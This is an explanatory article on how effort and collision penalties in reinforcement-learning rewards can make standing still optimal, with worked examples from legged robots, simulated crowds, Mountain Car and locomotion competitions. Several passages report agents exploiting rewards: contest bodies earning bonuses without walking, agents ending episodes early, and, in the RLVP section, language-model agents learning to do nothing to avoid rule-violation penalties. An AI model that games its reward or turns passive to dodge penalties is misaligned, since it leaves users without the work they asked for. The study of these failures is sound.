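# Effort, contact and collision penalties that teach reinforcement learners to do nothing

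## Rewards, penalties and the option of doing nothing

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. A program acts, a formula written by the designer scores the result, and training adjusts the program to raise the score. For robots and vehicles, the formula usually adds points for doing the task and deducts points for energy use, force, hard contacts or collisions, since a machine that moves violently to do its job will damage itself or its surroundings. A machine that stays still incurs almost none of these deductions, so training can produce a controller that does nothing.

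In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) trained ANYmal, a four-legged robot of about 32 kg, in simulation to move at commanded speeds. They write that low penalties on joint torque and joint velocity produce unnatural motion, while high penalties produce a robot that just stands. They call standing "a good local minimum" under high penalties. It is a minimum because they count costs, so lower is better. Training can produce this result without any malfunction, because standing scores well and no nearby motion scores better.

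### How a learner improves

At every time step the learning program, or agent, observes the state of its world, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. An episode is one run, which ends at a time limit or an event such as a fall, and its return is the sum of its rewards. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) describe many learning algorithms as alternating between estimating a policy's return and using that estimate to choose a better policy.

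Most algorithms also shrink later rewards, multiplying a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is below one. Hwangbo and colleagues used 0.9988 for walking, which halves the weight of a reward 5.77 seconds away. A lower discount factor reduces the value of any behaviour that requires effort now and brings rewards later.

Exploration noise is randomness added to the agent's actions so that it tries things it would not otherwise choose. Many algorithms also train a critic, which estimates future return, and use it to determine which actions the policy should favour.

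Reinforcement learning algorithms generally improve a policy through small changes. *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018) describes one of the simplest methods. The policy is a table of numbers $M$ that turns the observed state into motor commands. The algorithm draws a random direction $\delta$, runs one episode with $M + \nu\delta$ and one with $M - \nu\delta$, where $\nu$ is a small number, and moves $M$ towards whichever scored more, in proportion to the difference. Methods that train neural networks choose the direction differently, but they too mostly rely on information about policies close to the current one. If every small step from standing towards a gait scores less than standing, these methods tend to keep standing, even if the gait would score far more.

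### The idle policy and what it earns

Most of the rewards in this field have the form

$$r_t = r_t^{\text{task}} - \sum_i w_i\, c_{i,t}$$

where $r_t^{\text{task}}$ is the task reward, each $c_{i,t}$ is a penalised quantity such as squared torque or contact force, and $w_i$ is its penalty weight. *Bridging the Gap* (2026) gives a typical set of weights for three four-legged robots from the company Unitree. Matching the commanded horizontal velocity earns up to 1.5 per step, and the formula subtracts 0.0002 times the sum of the squared joint torques. The second number looks negligible. But torques of 25 newton-metres at all twelve joints have squares that sum to 7,500, and 0.0002 times 7,500 is 1.5, the whole of the velocity reward.

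The idle policy takes the null action, or stays where it is, for the whole episode, and the idle return is the total reward it collects. Which action counts as null depends on the controls. Hwangbo and colleagues trained a network that commands joint positions, and they point out that such a policy begins training as a standing controller, whereas one that commands torques falls a lot at first. The torque-controlled robot therefore has to learn to idle, which the position-controlled robot can do from the start.

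In the walking task of *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), the reward is forward speed minus penalties for heading error, tilt, sideways drift and falling. The idle return is about zero, because a robot that stands straight at its starting point gets no reward for speed and incurs no penalties. The idle return is higher in *Bridging the Gap*, where the velocity reward falls off as $\exp(-\text{error}^2/0.25)$. A robot that stands still receives 37% of the maximum velocity reward when commanded to move at 0.5 metres per second, and about 2% at 1 metre per second.

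Some reward functions reward an agent just for standing. The one-legged hopper in *Variable-Impedance Muscle Coordination under Slow-Rate Control Frequencies and Limited Observation Conditions* (2025) receives 1 for every step it stays upright and at most 1 more for moving at the target speed. A simulated humanoid in *Simple random search* receives 5 per step for not falling, so standing for 1,000 steps earns 5,000 minus a small penalty for the effort of staying upright. Bonuses of this kind led the search to policies that stood still for a thousand steps, so the researchers removed the bonus during training.

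### When the reward is at fault and when the learner is stuck

In a true idle optimum, no policy scores higher than idling under the reward as written. In a local idle optimum, a better policy exists, but every small change from idling scores worse. The two cannot be told apart by watching the robot, but they need different remedies. Better exploration or longer training will not help with a true idle optimum, because a stronger learner would only find idling more reliably, so the designer has to change the reward. In the local case, the reward may be fine, and the designer can change how the learner explores, where it starts, or how early the penalties are introduced.

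Jueng (2026), in *Q-Learning Lab*, separates the two diagnoses in a world small enough to solve exactly. An agent on a five-by-five grid starts eight steps from a goal worth 10. Each step before the last costs 0.1, and the discount factor is 0.95. Pits four steps from the start end the episode, normally with a penalty of 10. Jueng changed that penalty to a reward of 5, and the trained agent ended in a pit in all ten runs. It is tempting to conclude that the edited reward makes pits the best destination. The arithmetic is against it. The route to the pit is worth

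$$0.95^3 \times 5 - 0.1\,(1 + 0.95 + 0.95^2) \approx 4.0$$

and the route to the goal is worth 6.38. The agent kept landing in pits before it had found the goal, so the goal's value rarely spread back to the early squares. With a pit reward of 20 the agent again ended in a pit ten times out of ten, and this time the optimal policy goes there too, for a value of 16.86. The changeover comes at a pit reward of 7.774. Jueng reports having first misread the case of 5 as a badly specified reward. A pit is not a standstill, but the method carries over: find the best policy under the written reward and compare it with what the agent does.

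Nobody can compute the best policy for a robot with twelve joints. A weaker check is to take any policy that does the job, such as a hand-written controller, and compare its return under the reward as written with the return from doing nothing. If the policy scores higher, doing nothing is at most a local optimum. If it scores lower, the reward is suspect, though a more economical way of moving might still score higher than doing nothing. Knox and colleagues recommend checking more generally that when people agree one run is better than another, the reward ranks the two the same way.

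*RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) shows both kinds in one system. It trained language-model agents on system-administration and customer-service tasks, with a reward for finishing and a penalty for breaking rules on the way. Under the penalty alone, an agent that does nothing is never penalized, so idleness is a true optimum, and task success fell to zero in every such run. Adding the reward for finishing still leaves a local version of this problem. The algorithm compares several attempts at one task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails, the reward for finishing is the same for all of them and cancels out. Only the penalty then distinguishes the attempts, and the easiest way to avoid it is to stop acting. Li and Shi call this the "inaction trap".

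Passivity is avoidable. On TerminalBench, a benchmark of tasks done through shell commands, the agent trained with both signals committed 0.66 violations per episode, compared with 3.71 for an agent trained on outcomes alone. It also took about 13 productive actions, compared with 4. Both agents rarely finished the task (about 10% and 12% of the time), so the result is evidence about passivity and harm more than about competence.

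### Costs that spare the null action and costs that do not

An effort penalty favours idling because doing nothing incurs no penalty. If an idle policy also receives no task reward, its return is zero, and a policy that moves does better only if its task reward exceeds its effort penalty. An unskilled learner that moves is penalised immediately but receives no task reward, so its return is negative.

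An equal penalty on every step until the agent reaches the goal reverses this. With a penalty of $c$ per step and a time limit of $T$ steps, an agent that idles accumulates a total penalty of $cT$, while one that reaches the goal after $n$ steps accumulates $cn$, which is smaller whenever $n < T$.

Researchers call this second design the action-penalty representation. The goal-reward representation instead gives a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 on the way. *Exploration with and without a Map* (Koenig and Simmons, 1993) analysed the action-penalty representation for Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the future return of every action in every state. In their version, the estimates start at zero and the agent always takes the action with the highest estimate. Every action gives a reward of −1, so trying an action once lowers its estimate to −1 or below. The agent then prefers actions it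 hasn't tried, because their estimates are still zero. This also applies to standing still, which ranks below every untried action after one trial.

In a world of $n$ states, the agent reaches the goal in on the order of $n^3$ steps in the worst case, and Koenig and Simmons show that no method that starts without knowledge of the world has a better worst-case order. *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Koenig and Simmons, 1996) adds that changing the starting estimates can have the same effect as the penalty for each step.

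Under the goal reward, by contrast, all the estimates stay at zero until the agent happens to reach the goal. Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022) recount in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* that the learning time can then grow exponentially with the number of states. They repeated the comparison on a chain of 60 states, and the agent again learned faster with the step cost. The gap in value between the best and second-best actions was also larger with the step cost, at about 0.0485, compared with 0.0024 for the goal reward.

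A per-step penalty encourages an agent to act only if steps keep passing when it does nothing. Li and Shi warn against penalising unproductive steps because a language-model agent can stop taking steps. For such an agent, a per-step penalty is an effort penalty.

Discounting also weakens the incentive to reach the goal. Koenig and Liu (2000) show in *Representations of Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks* that without discounting, the best plan under equal step penalties is certain to reach the goal if any plan can be. With discounting, the best plan may risk a trap, such as a staircase for an indoor robot, because an endless series of discounted penalties has a finite sum. At a discount factor of 0.95, a penalty of 1 per step totals 20 if the agent never sets out and 19.1 if it reaches the goal in sixty steps, a difference of only 0.9. An additional effort penalty of 0.05 per moving step makes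 staying put the better policy.

### Potential-based shaping

There is one class of extra reward that a designer can add without altering the best policy. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, assign every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential (minus the distance to the goal, for example), and add to each move from $s$ to $s'$ the reward

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

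The terms cancel one after another when they are discounted and summed over an episode. If the potential is zero where the episode ends, only $-\Phi$ of the starting state remains, and this is the same for every policy.

An effort or collision penalty generally lacks this form. It depends on the action or the impact, and no later term cancels it, so a policy that moves accumulates a different total penalty from one that stands still. If the penalty's weight is large enough, it can change which policy is best.

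Designers often intend that, since a real robot uses energy, and the penalty's weight is then part of the task definition. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of humanoid running, observes that most of reinforcement learning's successes in robotics have relied on simpler added rewards that lack the guarantee.

### Freezing planners and early exits

A robot can also stand still without having learned anything from a reward. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) studies the "freezing robot problem", which affects planners, programs that predict how the surroundings will move and calculate a path through them. Once the crowd is dense enough, the planner classifies every forward path as unsafe, and the robot halts or makes needless manoeuvres. This happens because the planner predicts the pedestrians' movements independently of the robot's and so makes no allowance for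 people stepping aside. More accurate predictions do not solve the problem, because a packed crowd may leave no acceptable path even if the planner predicts exactly where everyone will walk. The planner needs a model in which people and robot make room for each other.

A trained policy can look the same from the outside. *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026) describes legged robots that, when trained from scratch, stop in front of stepping stones and balance beams to avoid falling and never cross. The remedy was to add a reward bonus for keeping forward speed within a range around the commanded speed.

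Penalties can also teach an agent to end the episode as fast as it can, whether or not it has completed the task. If every step has a negative reward, ending the episode stops the losses. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls this "termination bias". An idling agent, by contrast, lets the episode run to the time limit. *DERAIL* (2020) isolates the effect in an environment with three states, where the agent can move back and forth between two of them until time runs out or move to the third and end the episode. Leaving at once is the best choice if every reward is −1 and the worst if every reward is +1.

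If a fall ends the episode, a per-step penalty meant to get a robot moving may instead teach it to throw itself to the ground. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) tested survival bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 per step on a simulated two-legged walker, and a bonus of 1 worked best. When the bonus was too small, the walker fell forward, and when it was too large, the walker balanced but never took a step.

A per-step reward for staying upright can teach a robot to linger just short of its goal. *Learning Energy-Efficient Air–Ground Actuation for Hybrid Robots on Stair-Like Terrain* (2026) describes a robot with wheels and propellers whose episode ends when it reaches the goal, so it forfeits the reward for the remaining time. To compensate, the goal reward includes a term for the unused time.

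## When standing still is the best policy the reward allows

Simulated pedestrians illustrate a true idle optimum well because their reward is simple enough to work out by hand. Researchers have begun to train virtual crowds for games, films and evacuation studies by reinforcement learning instead of scripting them. People avoiding collisions tend to choose paths that save energy, so penalising energy use seems natural. Kwiatkowski, Kalogeiton and colleagues found in *Understanding reinforcement learned crowds* (2022) that a reward based only on energy can make standing still the best choice. The same group's *Reward Function Design for Crowd Simulation via Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives conditions for avoiding this problem.

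### The energy cost of a walk

Both studies use a standard estimate of what a person spends, in joules per second for each kilogram of body mass:

$$E = e_s + e_w v^2$$

Here $v$ is the speed in metres per second, $e_s = 2.23$ is the cost of standing, and $e_w = 1.26$ sets how fast the cost rises with speed. Walking $d$ metres takes $d/v$ seconds, so the whole walk costs

$$\frac{d}{v}\,(e_s + e_w v^2) = d\left(\frac{e_s}{v} + e_w v\right).$$

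The first term falls as speed rises, because a faster walker is on the road for less time. The second term grows. Their sum is smallest where the derivative, $-e_s/v^2 + e_w$, equals zero, which gives a best speed of

$$v^* = \sqrt{e_s/e_w} \approx 1.33 \text{ metres per second}.$$

That is an ordinary walking pace. At this speed the walk costs $2\sqrt{e_s e_w}\,d$, or about 3.35 joules per kilogram for each metre.

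A pedestrian who never sets out still spends $e_s$ per second until the time limit $T$, for a total of $e_s T$. Walking is cheaper only if

$$e_s T > 2\sqrt{e_s e_w}\,d, \quad\text{which is the same as}\quad T > \frac{2d}{v^*}.$$

Walking saves energy only if the time limit is more than twice the travel time. At the best speed, moving adds as much energy use as standing alone requires, so a walker uses energy at twice the standing rate. The energy penalty ends on arrival, so the pedestrian makes up for this extra use only by arriving with more time left than the walk took.

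For a goal 10 metres away, the walk takes 7.5 seconds and uses about 33.5 units of energy. Standing still uses the same amount in about 15 seconds, which is the break-even time limit. With a limit of 12 seconds, standing uses 26.8 units, and no way of walking to the goal uses that little. The 2023 experiments allowed 200 steps of 0.1 seconds, or 20 seconds in total. Standing for that long uses 44.6 units, so walking uses less energy for any goal closer than about 13.3 metres.

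With a long enough time limit, standing still is no longer the global optimum but remains a local one. If a pedestrian has 20 seconds to cover 10 metres, walking slower than 0.5 metres per second adds the penalty for moving to the penalty for standing, and the pedestrian still doesn't arrive in time. Walking scores better than standing only above about 0.6 metres per second. A learner that starts from rest and tries slightly higher speeds therefore gets a worse score each time, even if it always heads in the right direction.

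### How a discount factor changes the answer

The calculation so far weights every joule equally, but most learning algorithms give later joules less weight. With a discount factor of 0.99, standing still becomes the best policy overall in both studies. The table shows the calculation for the 10-metre walk with a 20-second limit. Figures are in joules per kilogram, and lower is better.

| Behaviour | Energy without discounting | Energy at a discount factor of 0.99 |
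|---|---|---|
| Stand still for 20 seconds | 44.6 | 19.3 |
| Walk at 1.33 m/s | 33.5 | 23.6 |
| Walk at 0.73 m/s, the best steady speed under discounting | 39.7 | 21.7 |
| Start at 0.33 m/s and speed up by 1% per step | 41.7 | 21.0 |

Walking increases the penalty before arrival and reduces it afterwards. At 1.33 metres per second, the increase is about 17 units and the reduction about 28. Discounting shrinks the increase to about 12, since it falls in the first 7.5 seconds, but shrinks the reduction to 7.5. The plan in the last row of the table has the lowest penalty of any that reaches the goal, but standing still has a lower one, so standing still is the true optimum. The break-even discount factor for this walk is about 0.994.

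With time steps of 0.1 seconds, a discount factor of 0.99 halves the weight of a reward 6.9 seconds ahead, which is less time than the 7.5-second walk takes. Halving the time step while keeping the same factor also halves this horizon, and can make standing still a better policy than walking even though the reward is unchanged.

Extending the time limit helps only up to a point. With a discount factor of 0.99, the total penalty for standing still forever is only 22.3 units, so walking more than about 13 metres is not worthwhile even with unlimited time. Kwiatkowski and colleagues suggest four possible remedies: no discounting, non-exponential discounting, a longer time limit, or a curriculum that starts the agent on an easier problem.

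*Reward Function Design for Crowd Simulation via Reinforcement Learning* also considers a penalty for pedestrians who have not arrived when time runs out, but discounting weakens this penalty too. At step 200 it counts for 13% of its nominal size, so in the 10-metre example it would have to exceed about 12 units before any walk became worthwhile. Without discounting, that walk would be worthwhile even with no such penalty.

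### How large a reward for progress has to be

The remedy that the 2023 study examines most closely is a progress term, a reward of $c$ for every metre by which the pedestrian gets closer to the goal. It pays during the walk, so the incentive to move no longer depends on savings that come later. For a pedestrian heading straight for the goal, the reward per second becomes

$$c\,v - e_s - e_w v^2.$$

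Standing still earns $-e_s$. Walking at the best speed earns $c\,v^* - 2e_s$, which is higher whenever

$$c > \frac{e_s}{v^*} = \sqrt{e_s e_w} \approx 1.68.$$

Above this value, each second of walking at 1.33 metres per second earns more reward than a second of standing, whatever the discount factor. Below it, walking at the best speed again means giving up reward now for reward later, and whether that is worthwhile depends on the time limit and the discount factor. A smaller term still favours some movement, but perhaps not enough to reach the goal. With $c = 1$, the most rewarding speed in each second is 0.4 metres per second, at which the pedestrian covers only 8 of the 10 metres before time runs out.

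Doubling the threshold has a further advantage. With $c = 2\sqrt{e_s e_w} \approx 3.35$, the reward per second simplifies to

$$-\left(\sqrt{e_s} - \sqrt{e_w}\,v\right)^2 = -e_w\,(v^* - v)^2.$$

This reward is zero at the best speed, 1.33 metres per second, and negative at every other speed. A pedestrian walking at the best speed is never penalised, so it doesn't matter how much the algorithm discounts later rewards. If the progress term has a smaller coefficient, discounting favours walking too slowly, because penalties count for less when they come later. A larger coefficient makes the reward for walking positive, so discounting favours hurrying to collect it sooner. The progress term also removes the local optimum at standing still, because the first small increase in speed towards the goal now raises the reward.

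The simplified formula is a squared penalty for departing from a preferred speed. The 2022 study had reached nearly the same form by a different method. It penalised $|v - v_0|$ raised to a power, with $v_0 = 1.33$, and a search found that a power of 1.92 made the total reward follow the energy curve most closely between 1 and 2 metres per second. Unlike an ordinary effort penalty, which is lowest at rest, this kind of penalty is lowest at walking pace.

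Progress rewards resemble the potential-based shaping of Ng and colleagues, with the distance to the goal as the potential, but they omit the discount factor. They are therefore not guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. Here the designer wants it to change, because standing still is the best policy when the only reward is a discounted energy penalty.

### What the trained crowds did

The 2023 study tested these predictions in five scenarios, with eight training runs for each method. One method was a two-stage curriculum that switched rewards after 200 training steps, so that pedestrians could learn to reach their goals before energy became the main concern.

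Training on energy without the progress term ended with energy scores of about 450 to 463, where lower is better. The base variants of the curriculum ended between about 58 and 115. These scores are on a different scale from the per-kilogram figures above, since standing for 20 seconds comes to only 44.6 on the per-kilogram scale. They can therefore be used to rank the methods but not to measure the energy a walk uses, and the gap is wide enough that the ranking is hardly in doubt.

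The ablations, which change one part of the method at a time, are better evidence than bad final scores of whether the reward or the learner was at fault. In some of them, a policy that could already reach its goals decayed with further training until the pedestrians stood still. The cause was not a failure to explore, since the policy had already learned to reach its goals, but that standing scored higher than walking under the discounted reward. In the run without discounting, the policy did not decay, as expected from the arithmetic.

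In the scenario with a car, the curriculum did worse than training on energy directly. Learning to walk first gives the learner a head start, but the learned behaviour may suit the second reward poorly. The study's other four scenarios would not have revealed this.

The 2022 study shows that the same arithmetic can also mislead evaluators. The training reward favoured approaching and reaching the goal and penalised collisions. It did not include energy use, which the researchers measured afterwards as an independent check. In a scenario called Crossway, 50 pedestrians had to cross the intersection of two corridors, each 20 metres long. At the highest collision penalty tested, 20 per collision, most pedestrians stayed where they were and the success rate fell, yet energy use was the lowest of all the settings.

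Kwiatkowski and colleagues attribute the lower energy use of standing still to a short time limit. Walking 20 metres at the best speed takes 15 seconds, so walking would use less energy than standing still only if the limit were above 30 seconds. The simplified model in their paper uses 200 steps of a twelfth of a second, or 16.7 seconds. The crowd that did not move used the least energy of these policies, so selecting by energy alone would have favoured it.

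With other design choices, one group of pedestrians walked efficiently to its destination while the other stood still, and the success rate levelled off at 50%. Energy use again looked very good. When every collision carries a penalty, a group that stays out of the way makes crossing easier for the other, so an average over the whole crowd can hide that half of it has learned to stand still.

### Rewards that come only at the end

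A reward can also favour idling for most of an episode and then a burst of activity. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2022), in *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, trained the four-legged robot ANYmal to reach a target between 1 and 5 metres away. Episodes lasted 6 seconds, and the robot received its task reward only during the last one:

$$r^{\text{task}} = \frac{1}{T_r}\cdot\frac{1}{1 + \text{distance}^2}$$

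where $T_r$ is the one-second duration of the reward. Penalties on joint torque, joint and foot acceleration, collisions and abrupt changes of action applied throughout.

The late reward was meant to free the robot from matching a commanded speed at every moment. A robot jumping a gap needs to speed up before the jump and slow down after it, and a reward for constant speed penalises both. In simulation, the robot trained with the late reward crossed gaps of up to 1.2 metres with 95% reliability, compared with 0.15 metres for a robot trained to track velocity. It climbed out of pits 0.95 metres deep, compared with 0.1 metres.

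Discounting, however, gives later penalties less weight. Walking incurs larger penalties than standing, and the task reward is the same whether the robot arrives after two seconds or after five. The best policy is therefore to wait and then run for the target at the last moment. If the penalty grows with the square of speed, the robot minimizes the discounted total over a fixed distance by multiplying its speed by $1/\gamma$ at every step. With a discount factor of 0.99, it would be moving about twelve times as fast after 250 steps as it was at the start. Such sprints strain a real robot and use more energy than an even pace.

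To counter this, Rudin and colleagues added a stalling penalty, which subtracts a small fixed amount at every step in which the robot moves slower than 0.1 metres per second while more than 0.5 metres from its target. In an episode of fixed length, a penalty applied at every step would subtract the same total from robots that wait and robots that walk, so it would not discourage waiting as the stalling penalty does. A robot can still escape the stalling penalty by creeping or pacing at 0.11 metres per second. How much this matters depends on the effort penalties, which discourage pointless movement.

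The researchers argue that the late reward removes the conflict between doing the task and saving effort, because a robot that arrives in time can move as economically as it likes. This holds only among policies that reach the target. The rewards and penalties are still added together, so if the discounted penalties for the journey exceed the discounted gain from arriving, the best policy is never to leave. The gain can be small when the target is near. A robot that stays 1 metre away already collects half the maximum task reward, while one 5 metres away collects about 4%.

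Learning was also more fragile. The reward came so late in the episode that the critic had trouble predicting the outcome, and a different random seed could ruin a training run. Rudin and colleagues shortened the episodes from 20 seconds to 6 and doubled the number of steps each robot took between updates. They also rewarded movement towards the target early in training, and removed this extra reward once the task reward reached half its maximum.

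Later systems combine late rewards with similar deterrents. *Agile But Safe* (2024), on fast running without collisions, penalises a robot for standing still when it is more than 2 metres from its goal and not facing roughly towards it. A robot that stands facing the goal avoids this penalty, but forgoes another reward that it can maximise only by running fast or being at the goal. In *GLST* (2026), a navigation system for robots that visit several goals in turn, the reward becomes active in the final seconds or at random moments before then. The random moments give a robot a reason not to wait until the end, since it might miss an earlier reward. The system also applies a constant penalty per step to discourage idling.

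*Sight Over Site* (2025) studies an inspection robot that must find a place from which it can see its target. The robot gets the same penalty for running out of time as for a collision, so it can't avoid a penalty by standing still. Discounting again weakens the timeout penalty, which comes after 100 steps and, at a discount factor of 0.99, would count for only 37% as much as an immediate crash. The robot is also penalised whenever it stays within a small neighbourhood for more than three steps in a row, and this penalty comes early enough that discounting barely reduces it.

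### Bonuses that a standing agent can collect

Designers of walking tasks usually add a reward for staying upright, because a learner that falls over immediately gets no practice at walking. In the 2019 Learn to Move competition, contestants had to control a simulated human body through 22 muscles so that it followed a map of target velocities with as little effort as possible. *Distributed Soft Actor-Critic with Multivariate Reward Representation and Knowledge Distillation* (Akimov, 2019) describes the first-round reward as a bonus for staying upright and a score for each footstep. The footstep score combined a bonus with penalties for effort and for missing the target velocity.

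A contestant with the username luckeciano pointed out on the competition's GitHub page, in *Is this reward function good for competition evaluation?*, that the footstep bonus grew with the duration of the step. A body could therefore collect most of the reward by stepping on the spot or taking a single footstep that lasted the whole episode. luckeciano later corrected the complaint to say that the target velocity at the starting position was not zero, so staying there did incur a penalty, though a small one. In one test, a single long footstep earned 47 points and lost only about 10 to effort and velocity errors. luckeciano warned that the leading entries might not walk at all.

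The organisers' later article, *Deep reinforcement learning for modeling human locomotion control in neuromechanical simulation*, gives the final weights, which support the complaint. Staying upright earns 0.1 points per 0.01-second timestep, or 10 points per second. Footsteps earn another 10 points per second, whatever the distance covered. The organisers chose this large weight to keep the reward for every footstep positive. The penalty for missing the target velocity is 3 points per metre of shortfall. If the target speed is 1 metre per second, a body that stays upright in place collects 20 points per second and loses 3, plus the penalty for the effort of standing.

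Walking may still have earned more reward than standing. A body that follows the target exactly avoids losing those 3 points per second, so walking is better if it adds less than that to the effort penalty. That penalty is the sum of the squared muscle activations, so the outcome depends on how efficiently the body can walk. But under these weights the entire incentive to walk was at most 15% of the available bonuses, and a clumsy walker could easily lose that much to the effort penalty.

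Another contestant collected some of these bonuses with a fixed set of muscle commands. *Constant baseline solution ~60 reward*, a post on the competition's forum, gives the commands, which keep the body standing for a while and earn about 60 points. The contestant tuned them by hand in an hour, without any learning. Running a fixed command like this before training is a useful test for any new reward because it measures the idle return.

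Song, one of the organisers, opened a discussion of the reward for the second round. The new version added two bonuses of 500 points, each for reaching a target location and staying within 0.3 metres of it for a few seconds. This raised the theoretical maximum to 1,500 points, while a body that never left its starting position could collect at most 500. AIcrowd's *NeurIPS 2019* (2019), the official competition page, lists winning scores of 1,490, 1,347 and 1,304, all far above that limit. Reaching the targets now scored higher than standing still, but it was still hard to learn. According to the organisers' article, only the top three teams managed to follow the target velocities.

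The previous year's competition, on walking with a prosthetic leg, had a similar flaw. In *Artificial Intelligence for Prosthetics* (2019), a collection of its solutions, one team reports that the original penalty for not moving was so low that agents stood still. The team multiplied the penalty by 8 and capped it at 12. Moving at the right speed still earned 10 points per step, while standing now earned slightly less than zero.

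Lowering the idle return this way is simpler than adding bonuses for distant targets. But if the return drops too low, the agent may learn to fall instead, as the walker in *Learning to Locomote* did when its survival bonus was too small.

Akimov's agents also stood still early in training, and adding a reward for pelvis speed got them walking. Even with that reward, a comparison agent with a conventional critic spent its first 30 hours standing with minimal effort. It eventually found a better policy under the same reward, so standing still was a local optimum.

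## Why learners stop moving early in training

Akimov's comparison agent eventually escaped its local optimum, but some learners never do. The reason is easiest to see in Continuous Mountain Car, a simulated task with two state variables and one action.

### What random driving costs

A car sits in a valley, and its engine is too weak to drive straight up to the flag on the right-hand hill. It has to back up the opposite hill first to gain momentum. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *GEP-PG*, describe the reward as 100 points for reaching the flag, minus $0.1a^2$ at every step, where $a$ is the acceleration, between −1 and 1. An episode ends when the car reaches the flag or after 1,000 steps.

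A car that never accelerates scores exactly 0. Full acceleration is penalized by 0.1 per step, or 100 over a whole episode, so any policy that reliably reaches the flag before the time limit scores higher than idling. With a discount factor of 0.99, full acceleration scores higher than idling only if the car arrives within about 240 steps. A car that always pushes in its direction of travel needs roughly a hundred, so idling is only a local optimum.

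Suppose an untrained learner picks each acceleration at random, uniformly between −1 and 1. The average of $a^2$ is then 1/3, so the effort penalty averages about 0.033 per step, or 33 per episode. If the learner reaches the flag in a fraction $p$ of its episodes, its average return is about $100p - 33$. Idling has a return of zero, so random driving matches it at a success rate of about one third, or slightly less because a success also ends the episode early. Random driving reaches the flag far less often than that because independent pushes mostly cancel out.

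### Two pulls on a Gaussian policy

Many algorithms draw each action from a Gaussian distribution. Its mean $\mu$ is the action the policy currently favours, its spread $\sigma$ is the exploration noise, and training adjusts both. Writing the action as $a = \mu + \sigma\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ has mean 0 and variance 1, gives

$$\mathbb{E}[a^2] = \mu^2 + 2\mu\sigma\,\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon] + \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon^2] = \mu^2 + \sigma^2.$$

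Over 1,000 steps at 0.1 per unit, the expected cost is $100(\mu^2 + \sigma^2)$. If $P(\mu,\sigma)$ is the chance of reaching the flag, the expected return is roughly

$$J \approx 100\,P(\mu,\sigma) - 100\,(\mu^2 + \sigma^2).$$

This uses one $\mu$ for all states and ignores both the penalty avoided when a success ends the episode early and the limits on acceleration. These simplifications don't change the argument.

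As long as no episode has reached the flag, the learner's data contain only the second term. Its slopes are

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \mu} = -200\mu, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial \sigma} = -200\sigma.$$

The first slope pulls the favoured action towards zero, and the second pulls the noise towards zero. An update with step size $\eta$ multiplies both $\mu$ and $\sigma$ by $1 - 200\eta$. With a step size of 0.0005, that factor is 0.9, so after twenty updates the favoured action and the noise are each about an eighth of their original size.

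The loss of noise does the lasting damage, because reducing the noise lowers the chance of success much faster than it lowers the penalty. Independent pushes add energy to the car's swing at a rate proportional to $\sigma^2$. For small swings without friction, the chance that the energy exceeds a fixed level is roughly $e^{-k/\sigma^2}$ for some constant $k$. Halving $\sigma$ raises that chance to the fourth power, so 10% becomes 0.01%, while the penalty for the noise falls only by a factor of four.

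Until the learner succeeds, the updates reduce the noise, which makes success less likely. An early success can break this feedback loop because its 100 points outweigh the penalties of several failed episodes, and the updates then make the actions that led to it more likely.

A common remedy is an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for staying random. For a Gaussian policy, the bonus amounts to $\alpha \ln \sigma$ per step. Balancing it against the penalty $0.1\sigma^2$ gives $\sigma^2 = 5\alpha$, so a bonus weight of 0.01 keeps the spread at about 0.22. The noise no longer vanishes, but the bonus doesn't affect $\mu$, which still shrinks to zero. The car then jitters at the bottom of the valley and is penalized for it.

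*MAP Propagation Algorithm* (2020) reports that its baseline, a network trained in the ordinary way, got stuck applying zero force whenever it failed to reach the flag in the first several episodes. Neither a larger variance nor entropy regularisation prevented this. The proposed method, which treats each unit as a separate learner that explores on its own, produced more varied movement but learned more slowly and had slightly worse final performance.

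### Why reaching the goal early matters

Colas and colleagues studied the problem with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which trains a critic and a network that outputs a single action for each state. Training adjusts that action to raise the critic's value estimate. Until the car reaches the flag, the critic's data contain only penalties that grow with acceleration, so training shrinks the network's action. Exploration noise is added outside the network, so the penalty can't shrink it.

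The researchers ran 1,000 trials with noise added to the actions and 1,000 with noise added to the network's weights. They stopped any trial in which the car had not reached the flag within 50,000 steps, the length of 50 full episodes. The car reached the flag in 22% of trials with action noise and 42% of trials with weight noise.

Colas and colleagues compared this with a goal exploration process, a search method that ignores the reward and begins by running random policies for a whole episode each. It reached the flag after about 3,800 steps on average, fewer than four full episodes, and usually while its policies were still essentially random. They conclude that the task is simple for a learner that the reward does not mislead.

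However, the comparison with action noise changes two things at once. A random policy responds to a given state the same way throughout an episode, so its pushes can build from one swing to the next, while random actions tend to cancel out. The comparison with weight noise is fairer because that noise also perturbs the whole policy. The gap there is still wide, so the penalty is the more likely cause.

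Noise that started strong and faded to zero worked significantly better than constant noise. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated running task with an effort penalty of the same weight, the two kinds of noise made no significant difference to final performance. The cheetah earns reward for speed from its first step, so it doesn't have to find the reward by luck before the penalty teaches it to stay still. An effort penalty is much more likely to stop a learner from moving when the task gives no reward at the start.

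In a sample of 20 runs with action noise, most never found the flag, and those that did learned unstably. An average over such runs can mislead because it mostly measures how many found the flag and may not match any single run.

Colas and colleagues then loaded the episodes from the exploration process into DDPG's memory and trained it on them. On Half-Cheetah, this raised the best score with weight noise from 5,445 to 6,118. On Mountain Car, it helped only slightly and the exploration process did better on its own, so having successful examples in memory was evidently not enough.

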